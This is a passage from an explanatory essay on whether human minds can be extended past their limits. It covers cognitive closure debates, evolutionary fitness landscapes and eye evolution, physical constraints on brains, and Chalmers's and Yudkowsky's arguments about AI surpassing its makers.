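Vlerick also objects that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge what the mind can do without considering its tools. This is like estimating how much a crane can lift from the strength of its operator. McGinn once mentioned flying as something people shouldn't even attempt, but Vlerick points out that people fly in airplanes.

McGinn could answer that more memory or computing power won't solve the mind-body problem if people lack the right kind of concept. Vlerick replies that tools also change how people reason. Kant argued that the human mind can conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, which would have made relativity unthinkable. Einstein thought of it anyway, with the help of mathematics and earlier physicists' work, though an unassisted mind may well be incapable of doing so.

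Boudry and colleagues add that people can keep combining their tools and inventing new ones. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space-time unless their biology changed, because they had never traveled near the speed of light or lived near a very massive object. The aliens would have been wrong, since humans came to understand curved space-time with little change in their biology.

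This story is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that people will never understand something. It is much weaker evidence that people can understand everything, because it includes only things they later discovered. The aliens might have been right that people would never understand some other things, but nobody today could name them.

The most powerful aid to a human mind may be other people. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of a particle called the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say the scientific community understands it collectively. That claim is reasonable if somebody understands how the main parts fit together. If nobody did, and each scientist understood only one part, it would be odd to say the community understood the whole.

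### Having an answer without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two senses of understanding. *Representing* an answer means having a true theory, and *grasping* it means finding that the theory makes intuitive sense. A theory can be fairly easy to grasp but false, like Ptolemy's theory that the Sun goes around the Earth. Other theories may be true but impossible to grasp.

Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Moving a square in a new direction produces a cube and doubles the number of corners from four to eight. Doing the same to a cube produces a tesseract, which therefore has 16 corners. It has 32 edges, with 12 from the cube's starting position, 12 from its final position and eight joining the corners of the two. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but probably no one can picture a tesseract the way they would picture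 a cube.

Quantum mechanics is the most important example. It assigns *amplitudes* to the ways something can happen, and physicists square the size of an amplitude to get a probability. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5. If only one route is open, the particle arrives with probability 0.25. But if both are open and nothing records which one the particle takes, the amplitudes add up to zero and the particle never arrives. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but it is hard to see how opening a second route could stop the particle from arriving. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

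Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses the two kinds of understanding. McGinn writes that the link between mind and brain is "numbingly difficult to make sense of". This difficulty is evidence that people may never grasp the true theory of consciousness, but it doesn't show that they can't find it.

The distinction is less of a problem for Chomsky's view. He notes that Newton thought it absurd for one body to act on another across empty space. Later scientists got used to the idea, and Chomsky thinks they stopped trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He allows that people might find such a theory even for something that remains a mystery, such as free action. Much of his disagreement with Vlerick and Boudry is therefore about what to call a mystery.

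But Vlerick and Boudry go too far when they say that an inability to grasp theories wouldn't meaningfully affect the prospects of science. In their later paper with Edis, they write that expert physicists often know what sort of result to expect before they calculate it, and that these intuitions, which come partly from familiar things such as ordinary waves, are vital for exploring physics beyond textbook examples. If so, a theory that nobody could grasp at all would be much harder to build on.

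An incomprehensible theory might also be hard to recognize as correct. In *Human intelligence*, Boudry (2019) gives the example of the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, whose answer to life, the universe and everything is "42". Quantum mechanics is far better than that because experimenters can test its predictions, but it is less clear how anyone would test an incomprehensible theory of free will.

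### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and colleagues suspect that if human knowledge has a limit, people will experience it as progress becoming slower and more expensive, with no definite point at which it has to stop. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that every advance in science makes the next task more difficult. They are also hopeful that strange ideas will come to seem more natural, as happened with the ideas that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

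Scientific progress could plausibly slow down gradually instead of stopping abruptly, but it could still have a limit. Suppose that every century science covers half of the remaining distance to some fixed point. It would be 1/2 of the way there after one century, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three, and it would keep advancing without ever reaching that point. Research could also halt in practice if it kept getting more expensive or needing more scientists, since nobody has unlimited amounts of either money or staff.

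### Questions and their answers

Dennett thinks the comparison with other animals is misleading because animals lack language. A monkey can't understand what an electron is, but it isn't puzzled by electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Chomsky and Fodor emphasize that people can understand an infinite number of sentences, so Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that best state the answer. He says that to make a convincing case, McGinn should produce a real creature that can definitely understand a question but could never understand its answer.

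Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, calls the argument from other species "pseudo-biological". He thinks it leaves out the most important biological fact, that language lets each human brain benefit from the work others have done. He therefore considers comparisons between human and dolphin brains almost irrelevant.

McGinn had already described an imaginary creature of the kind Dennett asks for. Its mind works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, by copying ideas from what it has perceived. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms, because it has never perceived one. The example shows that the idea makes sense, but it isn't the real case Dennett demands.

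Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, also defends the comparison with animals. Animals may be unable to understand some things for reasons unrelated to language, and in that case language wouldn't protect people from similar limits. Demircioglu adds that understanding a question can take very little knowledge. Someone who asks what physicists mean by space-time has asked about space-time, even if they know nothing else about it.

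Whether someone who understands a question can also understand its answer depends on the question. Anyone who understands "Is there a largest prime number?" also understands the two possible answers. But people wondered why children resemble their parents long before anyone could have understood an answer that mentioned DNA. They eventually learned enough to understand it, as Dennett would expect, but their ability to ask the question didn't guarantee that they would.

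Dennett later developed the point about sentences by imagining a library that contains every possible book. One of them must be the best short account of consciousness in English. But the library also contains every wrong account, so a reader would have to be able to recognize the right one. Dennett accepts that some things may forever defy human understanding, but he objects to declaring consciousness one of them after so little investigation.

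### What a proof would need

Boudry and colleagues think that people who claim a problem is permanently beyond human understanding bear the burden of proof, and should show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring anyone closer to a solution. They also see a paradox in McGinn's position, because he would have to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that people can never explain it.

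Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a method can't solve a problem. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. His result applies only to those two tools, and the ancient Greeks already knew how to divide any angle into three equal parts using a straightedge with two marks on it. Wantzel could prove his result because the rules allow only a few exactly defined steps. There is no comparable list of the steps open to a human mind, let alone to one with tools that nobody has invented yet. It is therefore unreasonable to demand a proof from McGinn, but his opponents also can't prove that people will be able to solve every problem.

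## What small improvements to biological structures can and cannot reach

Whether people can solve every problem is a separate question from whether their brains are extensible. Nobody has yet tried to improve a human brain step by step, but biology has a long record of other structures changing in small steps. Some became camera-like eyes, while the recurrent laryngeal nerve has kept the same needlessly long route for more than 300 million years.

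### Hills and valleys

Biologists often describe this kind of change with a *fitness landscape*, a map on which every possible set of genes has a place and sets that differ by one mutation are next to each other. The height of the ground is fitness, roughly how many offspring an animal with those genes can expect. A population climbs because the animals slightly higher up leave more descendants. It stops at a local optimum, a hilltop from which every step leads down, even if there is a higher hill across the valley.

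Two genes are enough to create a fitness valley. Suppose an animal with neither of two mutations has a fitness of 1.0, an animal with one has 0.9, and an animal with both has 1.2. A designer who knew these numbers would make both changes at once. Selection instead reduces the descendants of an animal with one mutation to about 35 percent of their original share of the population after ten generations, and to about 0.5 percent after fifty, so the first mutation nearly always dies out before the second arrives.

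A large population may still reach a better design that needs two mutations, even if each is harmful alone. Suppose each mutation occurs in one birth in 100,000. New carriers keep replacing those that die out, so at any time about one animal in 10,000 has the first mutation and about as many have the second. Some of their offspring will acquire the other mutation. With a million births per generation, an animal with both should appear about once every 500 generations, though it may die young, and if the species reproduces sexually, its offspring may inherit only one of the two. Bacteria, which number in the billions, have much better odds. But if the better design needs ten changes, each harmful without the other nine, no population is large enough.

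### An eye in 1,829 steps

In 1994, the zoologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long a camera-like eye would take to evolve through small changes that each made the image slightly sharper. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer above and a dark pigment layer below. In their model, the patch sinks into a cup, so that each cell receives light from fewer directions. The opening then narrows, as in a pinhole camera, and the material inside it becomes denser until it forms a lens.

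Nilsson and Pelger measured the changes in steps of 1 percent, so doubling a length takes 70 steps. Turning the patch into a hemispherical cup took 538 steps, and completing the eye took 1,829 in total. That is as much change as making something 80 million times longer (1.01<sup>1829</sup>).

To convert steps into generations, they multiplied the share of variation that offspring inherit (0.5) by the strength of selection (0.01) and the amount of variation (0.01). This gives a change of 0.005 percent per generation, a deliberately pessimistic rate. At that rate the eye takes about 364,000 generations to evolve, or less than half a million years for an animal that breeds every year. Animals have had eyes for over 500 million years.

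*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's account of eye evolution was a theoretical model, although people sometimes call it a simulation. No population in the model mutated or competed. Nilsson and Pelger worked out a path and showed that every step along it is an improvement, but they did not show that real animals would have followed it. They also took the light-sensitive cells for granted and assumed that a sharper image always helps, although an animal needs a nervous system that can use it.

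*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports that preliminary tests with different assumptions support the 1994 estimate, but notes that the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry. The New York Times (2026) also notes this limitation, adding that eyes needed new proteins to bend light in the lens and absorb it in the retina. Nilsson and other vision researchers have now proposed a more detailed history of the vertebrate eye.

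The real route may have been much less direct. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* suggests that a burrowing ancestor of vertebrates lost the eyes on the sides of its head but kept one in the middle, and that parts of that eye later became the two retinas vertebrates have today. If so, the 1994 model leaves out a large setback, though it is still right that small improvements can shape an eye.

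### A nerve and a retina that stayed as they were

The recurrent laryngeal nerve runs from the brain to the larynx, or voice box. It goes down into the chest, loops around a large artery and comes back up the neck, although it could take a shorter route. Wedel (2012), in *A monument of inefficiency*, explains how the detour forms in every embryo. The nerve forms behind the arteries near the heart while the head and heart are still close together. As the neck grows, the heart moves down into the chest and drags the nerve along.

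The detour is minor in people, but in a tall giraffe, whose neck can reach 2.4 meters, the nerve pathway is almost 5 meters long. Wedel estimates that the pathway was 28 meters long in the dinosaur *Supersaurus*, which had a neck of at least 14 meters. Nobody has seen a dinosaur's nerve, but all living descendants of the first four-limbed vertebrates, from frogs to birds, have the detour, so dinosaurs presumably had it.

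Rare human variations show why small changes don't remove the detour. In less than 1 percent of people, the right nerve takes the direct route because the artery to the right arm has developed abnormally. The left nerve takes it in about 0.04 percent, always in people whose internal organs are reversed left to right. In both cases the other nerve still loops around the aorta, the main artery from the heart. Straightening both nerves would mean rebuilding the major arteries, and a partial rebuild could easily be fatal. The detour may also do a giraffe too little harm for selection against it to be strong.

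Selection seems to have improved the giraffe's laryngeal nerve in ways that small changes allowed. Its fibers are thicker and better insulated, so they carry signals faster, which partly makes up for the nerve's length.

The vertebrate retina is a more disputed example. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back, facing away from the light, which has to pass through several layers of other cells to reach them. In squid and octopuses, whose camera-like eyes evolved separately, light reaches the light-sensitive cells directly, as *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* describes. According to *Neuroscience needs evolution*, the vertebrate arrangement is a historical accident. The cells originally faced outward on a flat sheet of tissue, which then rolled up into a tube and left them facing inward. This did no harm while the animals were tiny and transparent. By the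 time it mattered, turning the cells around would have disrupted the development of the rest of the visual system.

But the inverted retina isn't clearly worse. Baden and Nilsson argue that it has notable benefits that evolution might never have exploited if the retina had started the other way around. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes funnel-shaped cells that carry light through the retina's layers to the receptors. The laryngeal nerve is therefore the better example of a local optimum, because it is hard to think of any benefit in routing a signal to the larynx through the chest.

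### Evolution in a computer

Fossils rarely preserve enough intermediate stages to show how a complex feature arose. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) instead studied *digital organisms*, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The researchers could record every mutation in these programs.

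The original program had 50 instructions and could do nothing except copy itself. Its descendants could earn extra processing time by performing logical operations on strings of 0s and 1s. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and writes 1 wherever they match. Given 1100 and 1010, for example, it produces 1001. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both digits are 1, and otherwise gives 1. It takes at least five NANDs to perform EQU, so Lenski and colleagues multiplied processing speed by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, for EQU, and by smaller amounts for eight simpler operations. They then varied which of the simpler ones earned anything:

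| Simpler operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| Six or seven | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| None | 50 | 0 |

The populations with no reward for simpler operations failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all the rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of 50 instructions, so finding by chance alone one that performed EQU was extremely unlikely.

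No single stepping stone was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two rewards were missing. The lineages that reached it took between 51 and 721 steps, although sixteen mutations could have been enough. In one population studied closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU and also used 22 of those 35 for simpler operations.

The researchers rewarded convenient intermediate steps, which could be seen as biasing the experiment toward success. They reply that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features need such steps, and the last row of the table supports them. But the same result means that progress depends on whether the environment happens to reward the right steps. Even with every reward in place, 27 of the 50 populations never evolved EQU during the experiment.

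Some lineages also evolved EQU through a step that lowered fitness. In the population studied closely, one mutation destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that exact set of instructions, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation immediately before it appeared.

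### Getting ahead by losing something

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposes in *The Deformed Transformed* that human ancestors left a local optimum by losing abilities. He compares a species at a local optimum to a balloon trapped in a hollow in a ceiling, which can't reach a higher hollow unless something first pulls it down. For a person, the setback might be a mutation that removes an inherited way of solving a problem, so that they have to invent a substitute. Humphrey argues that if they survive at all, the substitute is likely to be better than what they lost, because most strategies that are at least as good as the old one are better than it.

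He offers hair loss as a "toy example". People without fur got cold, so they learned to make fire, which also cooked their food and kept predators away. His more serious example is memory. In an experiment in the 1960s, Donald Farrer showed three chimpanzees a picture above a row of four others and rewarded them for touching the one that matched. Once they were getting 90 percent right on 24 problems, each with its own row, Farrer removed the picture at the top. They still chose correctly at least 90 percent of the time, so they must have memorized the answer for each row. A person would probably find memorizing the answers too hard and look for a rule, and the rule "pick the one that matches" also works on new problems.

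Humphrey's other case is S., a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied from the 1920s. S. could memorize tables of hundreds of digits and recall them years later. But when he memorized a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6 and so on, he didn't notice the pattern. Humphrey suggests that human ancestors had minds like this, and that those who lost their exceptional memories had to start thinking in categories and rules.

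The proposal is ingenious but has little direct support. Evidence from three chimpanzees and one journalist can't establish what human ancestors remembered, and chimpanzees may have acquired their picture memory after the two lineages separated. Humphrey's statistical argument also applies only to those who find a good enough substitute, and doesn't address how many die before finding one. Furry neighbors could have used fire too and kept their fur, so it isn't clear why hairlessness would spread. The proposal works better for memory, because someone who can easily memorize everything has less reason to copy a neighbor's habit of looking for rules.

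### Spare parts

A population doesn't have to become less fit on the way to a better structure if it can go around the fitness valley. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this possibility in *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, drawing on the biologist Andreas Wagner's work on metabolism, the chemical reactions that turn food into the materials an organism needs. The bacterium *E. coli* has more than 900 of these reactions and can live on over 80 different sources of carbon. When glucose is the only source, more than 60 percent of the reactions are inactive, so the bacterium can gain or lose many reactions without any immediate effect.

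Changes like these are sideways steps on the fitness landscape. In the two-gene example, suppose the animal has a spare copy of each gene, so that a mutation in the copy does no harm. Fitness is then 1.0 with neither change, 1.0 with either one and 1.2 with both, so there is no longer a valley to cross. Wagner finds that a huge number of different sets of chemical reactions let a bacterium live on the same foods. By moving sideways among these sets, a population can get within one step of many new abilities.

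Hanson also describes a simpler case, a circuit with four input lines, four output lines and sixteen logic gates between them. Each gate combines two signals into one. The inputs can carry 16 combinations of 0s and 1s, and each can lead to any of 16 combinations of outputs, so there are 16<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, possible functions. There are more than 10<sup>50</sup> ways to choose and wire sixteen gates, which is over 10<sup>30</sup> for each function on average. If a function needs only four gates, almost any change to a circuit with just those four would break it. In a sixteen-gate circuit, the other twelve can change without affecting the output, and if one of them starts to compute something useful, a single new connection can make the circuit use it.

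Hanson says that four gates are enough for every possible job, which can't be right if each gate combines only two signals. There are fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> ways to wire four such gates, too few to cover 10<sup>19</sup> jobs. But his main point, that a circuit is easier to improve if it has more parts than its present job requires, doesn't depend on this claim.

He contrasts metabolism with the skeleton, which has no spare bones to put to new uses and so adapts much more slowly. He suggests that human brains are more like metabolism. On this view, a brain is an unusually large set of mental tools that can connect in many combinations, and learning is mostly a search for useful combinations. This would help explain why people can often recover abilities after brain damage, and it fits well with Dehaene's evidence that reading reuses older visual circuits.

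A brain made of general-purpose learning tissue might recover and adapt in the same way, so those facts don't settle the matter. Hanson himself raises a more basic difficulty, which is that spare parts use resources, so selection should remove them before they become useful. Wagner answers that bacteria need different reactions in different environments, so the parts aren't spare. Hanson doubts that this is enough, because selection would still favor dropping any part whose average benefit doesn't justify the resources it uses.

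A large toolbox makes it easier to find new combinations of existing tools, but even if Hanson is right about brains, there may be no easy way to make a tool that the brain lacks.

### What can evolve, in theory

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, tries to define exactly what selection can reach. He treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. Suppose that a cell can detect various chemical signals and has a rule for when to make a protein. For each combination of signals, *x*, there is a best response, *f*(*x*), which is +1 for making the protein and −1 for not making it. The cell's own rule gives a response *r*(*x*). If *D*(*x*) is how often each combination occurs, the rule's performance is

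Perf = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*)

A rule that is always right scores 1, one that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Selection depends only on this overall score, so it can favor one rule over another but can't use particular successes and failures to produce a better rule.

Valiant calls a class of rules *evolvable* if selection can get as close as we like to any rule in the class, from any starting point, using realistic resources. This means the population, the number of generations and the number of experiences can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of signals, such as its square. Exponential growth, such as doubling with each extra signal, is too fast.

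He proves that one evolvable class consists of rules that require all of certain signals to be present, at least when every combination of signals is equally common. Suppose there are four signals, A to D, and the cell should make the protein only when both A and D are present. It could improve like this:

| Cell makes the protein | Right responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| always | 25% | −0.5 |
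| only with B | 50% | 0 |
| only with A and B | 75% | 0.5 |
| only with A, B and D | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| only with A and D | 100% | 1 |

The first change is in a sense a mistake, since B is irrelevant, but it still raises the score because it makes the cell less wasteful. Every later change also raises the score, so it never has to drop along the way.

*Parity* rules can't evolve in this way. Suppose the cell should make the protein only when an odd number of A, C and D are present. Any rule that ignores even one of these three signals is right exactly half the time, so a cell whose rule uses two of them scores no better than one that responds at random. A population might find the right rule by luck with three signals, but with 100 there are about 10<sup>30</sup> groups that could be the relevant one, and the fitness landscape is almost completely flat with a single spike. Valiant shows that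 no other encoding of the rules avoids the problem.

Someone who could examine individual cases could easily work out a parity rule by switching one signal at a time and checking whether the right answer changed. This would identify the relevant signals after about 100 tries. People can therefore discover rules that selection could never have built into them. But a method of improving brains that relies only on overall scores would miss the same rules that selection misses, however clever the brains were.

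Parity may seem an unnatural thing for a cell to need, and Valiant says his theory predicts this, since organisms should be made of mechanisms that can evolve. He also thinks evolution can build structures of any complexity in layers, using what has already evolved as parts for the next layer, provided each layer is useful by itself. The digital organisms did something similar when they built EQU from simpler operations. His theory doesn't predict how often an environment will reward the right layers in the right order, and he calls the combination "serendipitous".

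### Physical limits on a larger brain

Physics limits what neurons can do, whether or not there is a path to a better brain. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes several limits on any attempt to improve a brain by adding neurons or speeding them up. The most obvious is the brain's large energy needs. Communication between cells accounts for about four-fifths of the energy the cortex uses.

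A larger brain also needs longer axons, the fibers that carry signals between neurons, and signals take longer to travel along them. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40 percent faster. If a brain were twice as long, wide and high, its longest axons would be twice as long, so signals would have to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. That would require axons four times as wide. Each would use eight times as much energy and take up 32 times as much space, in a brain with only eight times the volume. Real brains instead have fewer long-distance connections and some delay, but wiring still takes up a larger share of the brain as brains get bigger.

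The alternative is to make neurons smaller and pack them closer together, but smaller neurons are noisier. Neurons signal by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and random heat motion sometimes opens a channel by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" when they are about 150 to 200 nanometers across, because a single channel can then set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. A stiffer channel would be more reliable, but it would take more energy to open.

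Evolution has gotten past some limits. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so doubling the brain's mass adds only 60 percent more neurons. Most primate neurons stay small, so doubling the brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons. The human brain fits 86 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms. Someone who had studied only rodents might have concluded that a brain like ours was impossible.

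That is a good reason not to treat present trade-offs as permanent. But although the primate brain escaped a limit on how many neurons it could hold, it is still limited by wiring and noise, and its versatility doesn't help with either. A person can learn a new subject by changing the connections between neurons, but no amount of study will make their axons both thinner and more reliable. Similarly, selection could thicken and insulate the fibers of the giraffe's laryngeal nerve but never gave it a shorter route. A structure can be easy to improve in some ways and almost impossible in others, and the range of things it already does is a poor guide to which.

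In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the article, Laughlin says brains are more likely to face diminishing returns than a hard limit like the speed of light. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals all use the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. Evolution may have reached the best possible design. Alternatively, because all these animals inherited the same kind of neuron from distant ancestors, small improvements from that starting point may have led them to the same design, whether or not a better one exists.

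## The evolved mind as a starting point for designed ones

Even if every small change to a brain made it worse, people might still get past its limits, because they don't have to start from neurons. They could alter brains, copy the brain's design into a computer and modify the copy, or use their own minds to design something quite different. Each approach has different limits.

### Altering, copying and designing afresh

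The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests that people might enhance brains with genetics, drugs, surgery, implants or even better education. The birth canal wouldn't limit the size of enhanced brains, and people could make two changes at once where evolution has to make them one at a time. But very thin axons would still be noisy, and thick ones would still take up space and energy. Neurons are also slow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that a neuron fires only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. Chalmers expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage". In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) writes that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems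 will probably mean giving up that core entirely.

Copying the brain would remove the limits that come from living tissue. A *brain emulation* is a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its behavior. It could run on faster hardware, and researchers could test a change on a thousand copies and undo it if it failed. But the copy would have the same organization as the original. If the brain is at a local optimum because of how its parts fit together, small changes will make the copy worse too. And if people lack some concept needed to explain consciousness, a faster copy of a person will still lack it.

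A new design doesn't inherit the brain's organization, so it doesn't matter whether that organization is a local optimum. The designers still need to find a better design, or a method that finds one for them, and be able to tell that it is better. The limits that Turing proved for all programs still apply to whatever they build.

### Chalmers's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor more intelligent than itself. Chalmers develops this into an argument with three premises:

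1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
3. If it does, AI far more intelligent than any human will follow.

He uses "far more" to mean at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In all three premises, he assumes that no disaster interrupts the process and that nobody chooses to stop it.

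He supports the first premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it much faster.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people produce AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. The usual way of making a human-level intelligence is to have a baby, which isn't obviously extendible, because changing how people have sex doesn't make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. But people can improve almost any program they have written, and if they produce AI by machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

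The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than they are, and each machine then builds one 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The 49th machine will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as its human designers, if such a measurement means anything. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the machines will keep improving forever, but none will be more than about 21 percent above the human level.

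### The obstacles Chalmers allows

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of what he calls structural obstacles. He replies that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for instance, helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing comparable. The comparison is a little unfair, because Turing also had a mathematical education and the work of earlier logicians to build on.

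Chalmers doubts that human minds are already close to the best that any mind could be, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit so recently. He also doubts that people are not quite intelligent enough to design anything more intelligent than themselves, because they already seem able to simulate physical systems and improve on them.

He takes the problem of local optima seriously but thinks a design is less likely to get stuck in one when there are many possible ways to change it. If each of 20 possible changes independently had a 90 percent chance of making a design worse, the chance that all of them would do so is 12 percent. With 200 possible changes, it is less than one in a billion. In a brain, though, the changes aren't independent. Adding neurons almost anywhere requires more wiring, so a limit on wiring can rule out many improvements at once.

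Designers can also do what Chalmers calls "hill-leaping", which means noticing a promising kind of design some distance away and going straight to it. This gives them an advantage over natural selection, but somebody has to notice the design first. Chalmers allows that some regions of possible minds may be unreachable by either small steps or leaps.

His argument requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, not a single scale of intelligence. It leaves open whether other abilities would improve too. A 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, explains how they might not. In its example, a mind's power is the product of its scores, from 0 to 100, for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. A mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, while one with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power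 of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, designers will do better to build the lopsided one. A commenter on the post replied that humans specialized in fields like chemical engineering before evolution produced any specialist in them, so a general mind that learns specialties may be easier to make.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to the process is that people or machines won't want to continue it. That could keep a more intelligent system from existing, but it wouldn't count against extensibility, which is about the steps someone could take.

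### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky argues that human evolution didn't slow down as minds got better, as it should have if improving them had become much harder. By his rough dating, *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus*, and modern humans took only 1.8 million more. The changes to the brain also look modest. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and have a larger prefrontal cortex, but otherwise look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks most of the improvement must have been in how the brain processes information, because selection could have enlarged the brain in much less time.

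Yudkowsky also draws an argument from economics. When lamps become more efficient, people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting, but people who want more light may buy so many lamps that they spend more. Similarly, when brains process information more efficiently, selection can favor smaller brains that use less energy or larger ones that do more thinking. Because brains grew during most of human evolution, he infers that extra thinking was still bringing substantial benefits.

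Natural selection achieved all this very inefficiently. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a 3 percent advantage in a population of half a million. It has about a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 875 generations when it does, by the standard formulas Yudkowsky uses. Selection also can't plan ahead. Organisms have hardly ever evolved a freely rotating wheel, probably because half a wheel is no use, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it. Yudkowsky concludes that deliberate designers should find it easier to improve minds than evolution did, and that there is no known reason for the task to become suddenly harder just above the human level.

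The evidence for this is rather loose. Yudkowsky acknowledges that progress in intelligence is hard to quantify, and he judges it partly from throat shapes, tools and campfires. The fossils that Püschel and colleagues analyzed show brains growing faster in later species, as he would expect, but brain size is a poor measure of what a mind can do. He also acknowledges that if human ancestors competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a small mental advantage could have brought a disproportionate number of children. Small improvements in thinking would then look more valuable in the record than they were.

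### Brains or culture?

A more serious objection is that most of what separates humans from chimpanzees may come from culture. Franklin's crew starved where the Netsilik Inuit lived well, though both had the same kind of brain, so the brain alone doesn't explain human success.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope takes this furthest. He compares evolution to a slow process that adjusts how each brain learns. A brain takes billions of small learning steps in a lifetime, and then death erases nearly all of that learning before evolution takes a single step. Culture saves some of what would otherwise be lost. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he estimates that even if each generation passes on only one ten-thousandth of what it learns, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. According to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No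 Evidence*, Pope thinks this fully explains the sudden growth in human abilities. If so, the growth was a one-time gain from starting to save knowledge, and a better brain wouldn't repeat it.

"Fully" seems too strong. Many other animals learn from their parents, but none has built a civilization, so something about human brains must have made culture accumulate. Waring and Wood, in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, note that researchers still disagree about whether culture has directed human evolution or genes have constrained culture.

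*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines a different explanation of the jump, from another AI researcher, Paul Christiano. Chimpanzees weren't selected mainly for technology, science or accumulating culture, so a few simple changes could have made them much better at all three. Similarly, a truck might gain a lot of speed from the first few changes made for racing. Designers who aim for scientific ability from the beginning would already have made the easy changes, so they shouldn't expect such a sudden improvement later.

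Yudkowsky anticipates the objection from culture and replies that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He accepts that humans have crossed some thresholds that can be crossed only once, such as becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all. But he doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way past them, rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. People still spend years teaching each new person what others already know, while a computer can copy a trained program in full.

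It is reasonable to think that people haven't reached the limit of sharing knowledge, but the percentages are guesses. The culture objection undermines the inference that another fourfold increase in brain size would bring gains as enormous as those that came with the first. It matters less for a newly designed machine, which can both think differently and share what it learns more quickly.

### Machines that surpass their makers

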